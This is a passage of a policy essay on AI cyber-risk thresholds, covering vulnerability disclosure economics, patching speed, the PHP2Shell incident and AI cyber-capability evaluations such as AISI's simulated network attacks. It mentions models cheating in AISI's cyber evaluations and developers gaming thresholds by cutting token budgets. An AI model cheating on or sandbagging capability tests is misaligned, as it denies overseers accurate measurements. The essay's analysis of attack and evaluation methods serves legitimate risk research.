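A flaw in an old controller is much more like a flaw in a physical lock than a flaw in a website. Shevlane and Dafoe give a good example of a lock flaw, though they use it for another purpose. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Similarly, if a model finds a hundred flaws in an old controller, the attacker learns a hundred ways in, while the defender mostly learns that the machine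 needs replacing.

The owner of a vulnerable machine can disconnect it from the internet, put a filtering device in front of it or watch its traffic for anything unusual. An AI model can help find the machines that most need this protection. But someone has to visit each site to set it up, so rolling out these defences is more like vaccinating people than sending out a software update.

Machines that never get patched also complicate a threshold that depends on patching speed, because attackers can exploit them indefinitely. If regulators count these machines, the threshold may never rise. If regulators leave them out, the rule works well for everyone else but leaves a hospital with an old scanner at risk. A better rule would count each machine as exposed until its owner replaces or isolates it, so that the threshold could rise as that work progressed.

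### Four kinds of weapon under one heading

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differ from each other almost as much as they differ from cyber, but some policies treat them as a single category. For example, the 2025 wording of Amazon's threshold covered help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".

A chemical weapon doesn't spread from victim to victim. In 1995, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, far fewer than a pandemic could kill. Hazardous chemicals have many legitimate users across many industries. Bengio and colleagues note that developers and researchers have given less attention to testing chemical risks than biological ones.

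The main barrier to making a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is getting the material. Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and guarding those sources probably reduces the risk more than stopping a model from explaining radiation. For nuclear weapons, the attackers to worry about are mostly states. CSIS cites an argument that AI could help countries that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors develop nuclear weapons. A threshold based on how much a model helps beginners would therefore miss the greater nuclear danger.

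Cyber risk differs most from nuclear risk. Biological risk is closer to cyber risk because both fields have many lawful uses, but the worst-case harm from biology is greater.

### Differences of kind and of degree

One way to sort these differences is to ask which of them would disappear if defenders had much more money and time. Faster vaccine production would narrow the gap with software patches, so that difference is one of degree. No budget would turn a centrifuge blueprint into protection for a city, so that one is a difference of kind. The answers point to different rules:

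| Property | Kind or degree | What it implies for a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge produces the defence | Kind for nuclear, degree for biology | Give credit for defensive use in cyber, some in biology and none for nuclear weapon design |
| Speed of the defence | Degree | Let the threshold rise with measured protection, and count unpatchable systems separately |
| Materials and laboratories | Kind | Tighten biological thresholds if checks on suppliers weaken; assume no such checks in cyber |
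| Number of lawful users | Degree | Refuse narrow weapons knowledge to nearly everyone; vet users for advanced hacking |
| Frequency of harm | Degree for crime, little difference for catastrophes | Adjust limits by incident data only for ordinary cybercrime |
| Testing a whole attack | Kind | Act on partial evidence in biology; in cyber, also test complete attacks |
| Size of the worst case | Degree, but possibly very large | Leave a wider margin of safety for pandemics and nuclear weapons |

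The materials barrier is the hardest to turn into a rule. It is a reason to tolerate more biological knowledge in a model, because an attacker also needs materials. But the developer doesn't control that barrier and may not notice when it weakens. A biological threshold that relies on DNA screening should name screening as a condition, so the developer has to add safeguards if screening lapses.

The case for adaptive thresholds is strong for attacks on software that owners can update, because the defence is quick and cheap and researchers can measure it. It is much weaker for attacks that could shut down a power grid or a hospital's old equipment, where repairs are slow, past incidents offer little guidance and people could die, much as with biological risk. A regulator could reasonably revise the threshold for updatable software every few months and keep the one for critical systems fixed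 until their owners have shown that the systems are protected.

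## Whether defenders fix flaws before attackers use them

A threshold that rises as software gets safer assumes that finding flaws makes software safer. Eric Rescorla (2005) questioned that assumption in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it. When a researcher reports it and the maker publishes a patch, attackers everywhere learn of it on the same day, but many owners take months to install the patch. A well-meaning researcher can therefore cause break-ins that would not otherwise have happened.

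Reporting the flaw is still worthwhile if an attacker would have found it anyway and used it in secret. Rescorla compares the two outcomes. A report leads to some public damage, from attacks on machines that don't have the patch yet. Silence leads to no damage if no attacker ever finds the flaw. If one does, secret damage comes first, and the same public damage follows once the maker notices and publishes a patch. Reporting therefore reduces expected harm only when

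chance that an attacker finds the flaw × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

If secret and public attacks do equal damage, the chance has to exceed 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage, because few attackers take part in them and news of them tends to leak. If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, the chance has to exceed 67%.

### How many flaws are left

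The chance that defenders fix a flaw before attackers use it depends on how many flaws the program contains. Suppose researchers find and fix 40 flaws over a program's lifetime. If the program started with 50, an attacker would probably look for a way in and find the same ones, so fixing them leaves few to use. If it started with 50,000, the attacker will almost certainly find different flaws, and the 40 fixes give almost no protection.

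Nobody can count the flaws directly, but reports of new flaws would become rarer over the years for the first program and keep arriving at the same rate for the second. Rescorla looked for such a decline in 1,391 flaws from a public database and found only weak signs of one. On the reading most favourable to flaw-finding, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years, but the data were also compatible with no decline at all.

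Rescorla added that even if attackers eventually find every flaw, later harm is better than harm now. If society discounts future losses by 3% a year, his most favourable estimate implies that reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if it would do at least 12% more damage when an attacker finds it first. He thought so large a difference was unlikely. He may have been too confident, since 12% isn't much and, as he acknowledged, an attacker who alone knows of a flaw can pick the most valuable targets.

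The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attackers and researchers find different flaws. When Rescorla defended it on a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that long experience had taught him the opposite. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough. Ozment (2005) then collected data on rediscovery, and also found that reports of flaws in the old code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit it unusually carefully, were declining. A larger study the following year confirmed the decline, but found that it started later and was slower than he had thought. Defenders who work long enough can apparently use up the flaws in a program, at least one that gets as much attention as OpenBSD.

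### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 the think tank RAND published a study of a private collection of zero-day exploits, which researchers rarely get to see. *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* reports that the flaws stayed usable for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter of them for more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such a collection, so an attacker who held 100 zero-days would lose about six a year this way.

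In *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Schneier (2017) introduced a paper he wrote with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris, which gave a much higher figure. They studied reports about browsers, phone software and other widely used programs, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. At that rate, the attacker would lose 15 to 20 of the 100.

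The two studies measured different things. Professionals had chosen to keep the flaws in RAND's collection, so those flaws were probably harder to find than most. RAND could also count only discoveries that someone made public, so it would have missed attackers who found the same flaws and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied software that many people search for flaws to earn rewards, which makes duplicate discoveries more likely. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, caution that the percentage of flaws rediscovered also changes considerably with the length of the period studied. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, also disagrees with RAND. He told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that in his experience zero-days last about a year.

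A small example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular program. If the maker patches it, attackers will do $1 million of damage to owners who install the patch late. If an attacker finds it first, secret attacks will do $4 million of damage, followed by the same $1 million after the patch. These sums are invented, and the example assumes, as Rescorla did, that anyone who finds the flaw again is an attacker. The expected cost of leaving the flaw alone is then:

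| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Over 1 year | Over 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | $0.29 million | $2.2 million |
| 20% | $1.0 million | $4.5 million |

Patching costs $1 million at either rate. At RAND's rate, the program must stay in use for almost four years for patching to break even, compared with one year at the higher rate.

Faster installation matters even more in this example. If owners installed the patch quickly enough to cut public damage to $200,000, patching would pay for itself within the first year, even at RAND's rate. Rescorla likewise wrote that more automatic patching would make disclosure look more attractive.

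Both estimates come from a time when few people could find difficult flaws. Now thousands of people can search with the same few models, which should make rediscovery more common. For example, OpenAI also found the two PHP flaws independently, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. That means three teams, including Calif and Wiz, found them within about eleven weeks.

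That is one famous case, and flaws that only one team finds rarely get written about. Palo Alto Networks' comparison of models suggests a more modest overlap. Another model also found between a fifth and a third of the flaws that each of its two named models found. This compares single searches, whereas RAND's 5.7% is a yearly rate, but it still makes RAND's figure look out of date. A higher rate of rediscovery weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone and gives defenders who find a flaw first less time to fix it.

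Stronger models also make it harder to answer his question about how many flaws are left. According to The Vanguard USA, people had in 2024 identified some of the problems behind the PHP flaws but judged them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said that an attacker couldn't have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Defenders might fix every flaw that today's models can exploit and then find that next year's model can exploit hundreds more.

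### When both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can favour attackers at first and defenders later. This can happen in software because a program has a limited number of flaws, and an attacker needs one that the defenders have missed.

A simplified version of the argument fits in a short table. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that each side has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. Attackers then hold about 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that the defenders don't know about:

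| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers know |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | About 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

While both sides find few flaws, better tools mostly help attackers, because defenders will probably miss whatever attackers find. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves fewer that only attackers have found. This is the best theoretical support for Carlini and colleagues' hope that language models will favour defenders after a rough transition.

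Even in the last row, where both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is about a 63% chance that the attackers know at least one that the defenders don't, and one may be all they need. It's hard to tell which row describes real software, because nobody knows how many flaws real programs contain. In DARPA's contest, seven systems together found about four in five of the flaws planted by the organisers. If natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, that would put defenders well past the halfway point.

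Defenders can also find a larger share of the flaws than attackers do. If each side independently finds half of 100 flaws, attackers have 25 to themselves. If earlier access to a better model lets defenders find 80%, that number falls to 10. Restricted access programmes are meant to give defenders this advantage.

However, the table treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, even though someone still has to write a patch and install it on every machine. Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson added those steps in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), which uses mathematical models to study how AI improvements could affect phishing, the discovery of flaws, and the race between patching and exploitation. They found that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit writing would help attackers more than automatic patch writing would help defenders.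 But tools that get patches installed faster could matter more than either.

That result makes sense, because a new exploit works at once, while a new patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Even if a team cuts the time to write a patch from two weeks to a day, an owner who takes six weeks to install it leaves the machine exposed for six weeks after attackers can read the patch. The models behind the result predate systems like Claude Mythos Preview, but they show which steps to measure.

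### From a report to a patch

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether reported flaws get patched. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%, and issued public advisories for 65. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic was relying on Claude to spot those fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly so they had time to design patches.

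In the same update, Anthropic said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only flaws that have already been patched, so it is consistent with fixing one in seven. The real average is probably longer, because it would include the difficult flaws that are still open.

The patch numbers had improved by November, though it's hard to say by how much. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws, far more than VulnCheck could find in the public ledger. That count covers every level of severity, so it can't be compared with the 75 serious flaws in May. It amounts to roughly one patch for every nine open-source flaws that Anthropic had counted as found by October. The 90-day period for all flaws reported by 22 May had ended by 20 August, so the first of Anthropic's reasons no longer applied to them.

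Organisations do much better at fixing flaws in code they own. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with outsiders. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and a company can fix a minor flaw much faster than a critical one. Mozilla, which had staff to do the work, fixed all 271 Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview.

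### From a patch to every machine

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch, and had fully fixed only 26% of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. In May, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, told organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible", according to Hindustan Times. Verizon's median is 86 times as long, although it includes less urgent systems.

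Attackers don't always move quickly either. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year, and compares that evidence with the date when each flaw's CVE entry came out:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before publication or within a day of it | 116 | 23% |
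| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

In more than 60% of these cases, defenders had over a month between the flaw's publication and the first known attack. If patches were available, a hospital that installed every patch within a month would have fixed most of these flaws in time. The true share is somewhat lower, because attackers may have used a flaw for weeks before anyone noticed.

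In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, so defenders had less time to fix flaws that were already public. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to fix a flaw would still finish 37 days before the median attack, down from 77. However, half the attacks come before day 80, and half the organisations take longer than 43 days.

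### PHP2Shell

In the PHP case, later known as PHP2Shell, defenders found the flaws first but nearly failed to fix them before attackers used them. PHP runs on about 70% of the world's websites.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | Developers learn of the memory problem behind one of the flaws, but the repair stalls |
| Early August 2026 | Calif finds the flaws and shows that they are exploitable |
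| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers circulate online, and PHP posts an advance notice |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the patches, a day earlier than planned |
| After 24 October | Researchers confirm a successful attack for the first time |
| Mid-November | News coverage reports a handful of confirmed break-ins |

The repair was slow partly because few people were available to do it. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Several people eventually worked on the problem full time, including at weekends. The foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said nobody could have worked on it full time without the foundation's funding.

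A consultant then posted about the flaws on a public forum after a contact told him, wrongly, that there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026) adds that other leaks were already circulating, and that the security company Chainguard released its own fix more than six hours before PHP did, a decision its chief executive defended. Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone who knows about a flaw keeping it secret, which is harder when most of the web uses the program and many people must be told.

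Sources disagree on whether attackers exploited the flaws before the patch. Barron said that nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix came out. Amazon reported an attempt four days before the fix from an anonymised address, probably by a hostile group, and couldn't tell how the group had learned of the flaws (quoted in Richter (2026), *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP*). The two statements are compatible if the attempt couldn't have worked. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Amazon said it was unclear whether the attempts it saw would have succeeded against real systems.

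Many more attempts followed the patch. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom Richter quotes, counted thousands across its network in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted "a mass of incidents". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they couldn't fix immediately. The British government took 32 of its services offline. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down a widely used site for economic data.

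The expected mass of incidents had not occurred by mid-November. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) describes the first confirmed successful attack, which was against a researcher's decoy. About three weeks after the patch, a security consultant said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that the few confirmed break-ins mainly involved one make of firewall whose administration pages were open to the internet. He added that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

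Defenders deserve only part of the credit for this. Cloudflare began filtering known attacks for its customers about nine hours before the announcement, which protected sites whose owners hadn't patched or couldn't. But the flaws were much harder to exploit on a live site than in a demonstration, and many of the posted exploits didn't work. If the flaws had been as easy to exploit as the one in FreeBSD, four days of leaks before the patch could have been disastrous.

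The case also fits Rescorla's argument, because the great majority of recorded attempts came after the announcement. Yet at least three friendly teams had found the flaws within a few months, so a hostile team would probably have found them soon if Calif had kept quiet. With rediscovery that fast, reporting was the right choice even by Rescorla's formula, unless secret attacks would have done almost no damage.

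### Attacks without a human operator

Four weeks after the PHP patch, Google reported finding a system that automatically turned patches for popular web software into attacks on sites that hadn't installed them. No person had to approve each attack. The attackers had left the system's server open to the internet by mistake. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education sites, and a note in the system's settings described it as a pilot.

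The server also held data stolen from victims. However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the theft. The server also held ordinary hacking tools that could have been used to steal the data. The report is therefore good evidence that someone has built such a system and used it against real sites, but it gives little indication of how often the system succeeds.

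Other cases from 2026 show attackers moving fast with some human involvement. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent built by Hacktron had found for defensive purposes. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. In late August, researchers used AI to build working attacks on two flaws in a system that manages office printers within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Hindustan Times reports that four days after that disclosure, a security firm watched an attacker hit hundreds of organisations, probably with AI's help.

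An organisation that patches in 43 days would have been exposed for more than five weeks in both cases. The BeyondTrust flaw is the kind Rescorla worried about, because a defender's discovery gave at least six groups a way in. This would count against the discovery only if attackers wouldn't have found the flaw themselves, and nobody knows whether they would have.

Google found that the automated tools attackers use to move faster generate traffic and leave traces in their code that investigators can recognise, though it expects the tools to become stealthier. It also found that the models sometimes invent details or even targets. Defenders sometimes act first. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker was planning to use it widely, and Google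 thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation* (2025) reported a similar claim about the SQLite flaw. Google was the only source for both claims.

### More attacks, but a tiny share of flaws

Google's data for 2026 can be read as either reassuring or worrying. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in that period. But it also recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18.

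The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number rises, because the number is the share multiplied by the total. With invented shares of 0.3% for January's flaws and 0.2% for August's, the share would have fallen by a third, but the number would have risen from about 15 to about 21. A security team has to deal with the number of exploited flaws, but the share matters more when it is deciding which patches to install first, since it can safely postpone most of them if it can tell which ones matter.

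The share is also too low because some of August's 10,740 flaws will be exploited later. A flaw disclosed in late August had been public for only a few days when Google's count ended, and in VulnCheck's data most exploitation starts more than a month after publication. This matters more in a year when disclosures doubled, because an unusually large part of the total is new.

Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, and it warns that the figures can change as it learns of older incidents. August 2026 had 22, and without that month the 2026 average would be a little over 9, hardly more than in 2025. Yearly totals also fluctuate. SecurityWeek's *Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and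 90 for 2025. The 2026 rise could be the result of one bad month or the start of a longer increase.

Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation comes from n-days. As a rough check, subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about 3 a month in 2025 and between 6 and 7 in 2026. Exploitation of n-days therefore roughly doubled, while zero-days rose by about a third. The counts may not match exactly, but they are consistent with attackers having gained most from public patches.

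Not every source shows a rise. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity flaws in the second quarter, double the number a year earlier, while newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40. VulnCheck's count of 495 in six months is far higher than Google's or Rapid7's, probably because it draws on more sources and includes old flaws. Counts that differ this much can easily show different trends.

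### What the counts can't show

AI may have contributed to the rise in Google's count, and the timing fits, but Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to turn patches into exploits. The rise could also have other causes. When disclosures double, attackers have more flaws to choose from, even if they work exactly as before. Security companies could have become better at noticing attacks, and more criminals could have taken up hacking for reasons unrelated to AI. Evidence from particular cases, such as the server in Google's November report, is more useful because investigators can see the tools, but a few cases aren't enough to estimate how much of the total such cases explain.

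The low share of flaws that attackers exploit doesn't show that defenders are winning. Most flaws were never much use to an attacker, and before AI, too, criminals needed no more than a few hundred good ones. Flaws that AI finds seem more attractive to attackers. According to Help Net Security, half of those that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the machine, compared with 26% of the others. But attackers seem to treat AI-discovered flaws like any other. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws in VulnCheck's data, the same rate as for everything else.

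That 1.3% is about 14 flaws out of 1,061, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. There is even less data on Glasswing. By the middle of the year, its findings had led to 126 published CVE entries, and VulnCheck had confirmed that attackers had exploited one of them. At the general rate, we would expect one or two. This result doesn't show that Glasswing's discoveries helped attackers or that they were safer than other discoveries.

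The biggest gap in the evidence is how many attacks defenders prevent by fixing flaws first. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that a criminal would have found a month later, no database records the prevented attack. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing similar programs. For example, they could count the zero-days that attackers later use in a group of open-source libraries that AI has searched thoroughly and in a matched group that it hasn't. If finding flaws protects people, the first group should have fewer. The study would need several years and many libraries because exploited zero-days are rare, and the owners of the unsearched libraries might fairly object to waiting.

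### Whether defenders hold a temporary advantage

Anthropic argued in May that Glasswing gives the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because they can use a strong model before attackers have a comparable one. It also warned of new risks during the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. The claimed advantage applies to finding flaws, not to patching them.

Defenders probably have an advantage in finding flaws, at least where they control the software. They got Mythos Preview months before comparable open models appeared, and they can read source code that attackers often can't. A browser maker or cloud company that finds a flaw can fix it and send everyone the update before outsiders know about it. The fall in the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication is weak evidence of this advantage. So is the fact that zero-days have risen only modestly,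 if August proves to be an exception.

Critics can reply that attackers can benefit from Mythos Preview without access to it, because the more flaws defenders find with it, the more patches they publish for attackers with cheaper models to learn from. The median time to install a patch is 43 days, so thousands of extra patches would give attackers thousands of extra opportunities to exploit flaws before the fixes are installed, and a small security team may not get to the important patch in time. N-day exploitation doubled in Google's data, which is consistent with this argument but also with other explanations.

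Both sides may therefore be right about different defenders. Someone who uses an up-to-date browser is probably safer because of this work. The owner of a small website who updates it twice a year is probably in more danger than before, at least until easily exploitable flaws become scarcer. Jake Williams, a security specialist whom The Vanguard USA quotes on the PHP flaws, expects more old bugs to surface but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, the extra danger will pass, but it could last for years if better models keep making new kinds of flaw exploitable.

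Time alone won't turn the advantage into lasting protection. Lohn and Jackson's result suggests that the best investment is in getting patches installed, and figures from Verizon and Glasswing show that too few are. Automatic updates help most because they remove the owner's delay. Filters such as Cloudflare's can protect systems for some of the remaining time before a patch is installed. More staff for projects like PHP would shorten the wait for a patch to be released.

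An adaptive threshold should therefore depend on the share of machines that are protected. A count of flaws found, such as the 129,000 from Glasswing's partners, would have let the threshold rise while many owners were becoming more exposed. A count of published patches would have the same fault. On 21 October, PHP had patches for every version it supported, but nearly 73% of installations were running versions past the end of support. For some of those versions, PHP published repairs only as source code, and for the oldest it published none.

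## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

An adaptive threshold requires measuring both what attackers could do with a model and how well defenders protect their machines. A fixed threshold requires only the first measurement, which researchers have worked on for longer. They moved from short puzzles to simulated company networks and then to current commercial software because models kept solving the easier tests.

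### What the tests involve

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of these tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks that a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years of security experience. The exercises are easy to score, but each tests only a few skills in isolation.

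CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known, real vulnerabilities by writing an input that triggers each one. Anterola and colleagues cite a best score of about 20% on the full set, from a 2025 study. They also cite 81.8% for GPT-5.5, on a subset and in OpenAI's own test setup. The two scores come from different models, tasks and supporting software, so a threshold of "half of CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified the tasks and the setup.

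ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a full exploit. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory at will, take control of what the program does next, and finally run arbitrary code. Models get credit for the early stages, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing an exploit for any of the flaws. It would have crossed a threshold set at a score of 30%, but not one that required at least one working exploit.

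AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", tests whether a model can carry an attack through to the end. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

All of these tests use flaws that the testers already know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which uses current software and devices with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a zero-day to succeed. This is close to what the highest thresholds describe. When Irregular and OpenAI ran the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular's difficulty labels were poor predictors of which challenges the models would solve. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of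 the "Medium" ones, and Sol did slightly better on "Hard" than on "Easy". Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". A threshold that refers to "hard" tasks would depend on labels that people assign before any model has tried the tasks.

### Results on The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that simulates industrial systems, in three of ten runs. The first version had failed to finish it.

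The last column gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true completion rate. A dash means AISI's posts give no average for that version.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs | Possible true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | — | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
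| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| Best closed models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 26 to 93% |

Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 had two complete runs out of ten, a figure they took from the document OpenAI published with the model. AISI, which designed the network and reported its own results in May, gives three. AISI's figure is the better one to use because it is more recent and comes directly from the tester, though the May post doesn't explain the difference. Two out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 3% to 56%, so using three instead hardly changes what anyone can conclude about the model.

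CAISI and AISI don't name the best closed models in their July assessment, but they report that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack by then. No post title on AISI's list up to 26 October 2026 announces newer results on this network, and the posts described here don't give a score for GPT-6 Astra.

### What ten runs can show

Kimi K3 completed one run and Opus 4.6 completed none. Kimi K3 therefore crosses a threshold that requires a single success, such as the lowest one Anterola and colleagues proposed, and Opus 4.6 does not. But the two models performed almost equally. Excluding its one complete run, Kimi K3 averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 also had a true completion rate of 10%, it would have had a 35% chance of completing none of its ten runs.

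The same caution applies to improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three versus six successes would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Testers have to check such updates, because a developer can change a model considerably without renaming it.

Anterola and colleagues report a success rate below 5% for several models that never completed the attack, including Opus 4.6. Ten failures can't establish that. It would take 72 runs without a success to bring the top of the interval below 5%. AISI says a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100, and the 368 needed to rule out a rate above 1% would cost about $31,000. More expensive models would cost more to test, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model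 can afford these tests.

More runs don't help if some of the successes aren't genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How much computing to allow

A test normally stops an AI agent after it has used a set number of tokens. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference to the results, because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. Newer models can recover from mistakes and keep going. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

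In a study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), cited by Anterola and colleagues, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on the simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Some published failures are less informative than they look. Anterola and colleagues count 15 failed runs for Claude Opus 4.5, which would put its true completion rate below about 22%. But AISI gave the model only five runs with the full 100 million tokens, and the runs that stopped at 10 million had almost no chance of completing the attack. Five failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 52%.

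AISI found that success on its shorter tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubles. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, this model would be below it when tested with 10 million tokens and above it with 15 million, so a developer could keep the model under the threshold by ending the test early.

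One remedy is to fix the token limit in the rule, as Anterola and colleagues do at 100 million. A fixed limit makes models comparable, but attackers don't have to stop there, and tokens keep getting cheaper. At the list prices AISI used in July, 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and one in ten works, each success costs $850, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. A threshold could use the fixed limit to compare models and the cost per success to judge whether criminals would find an attack worthwhile.

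### Tests that models outgrow

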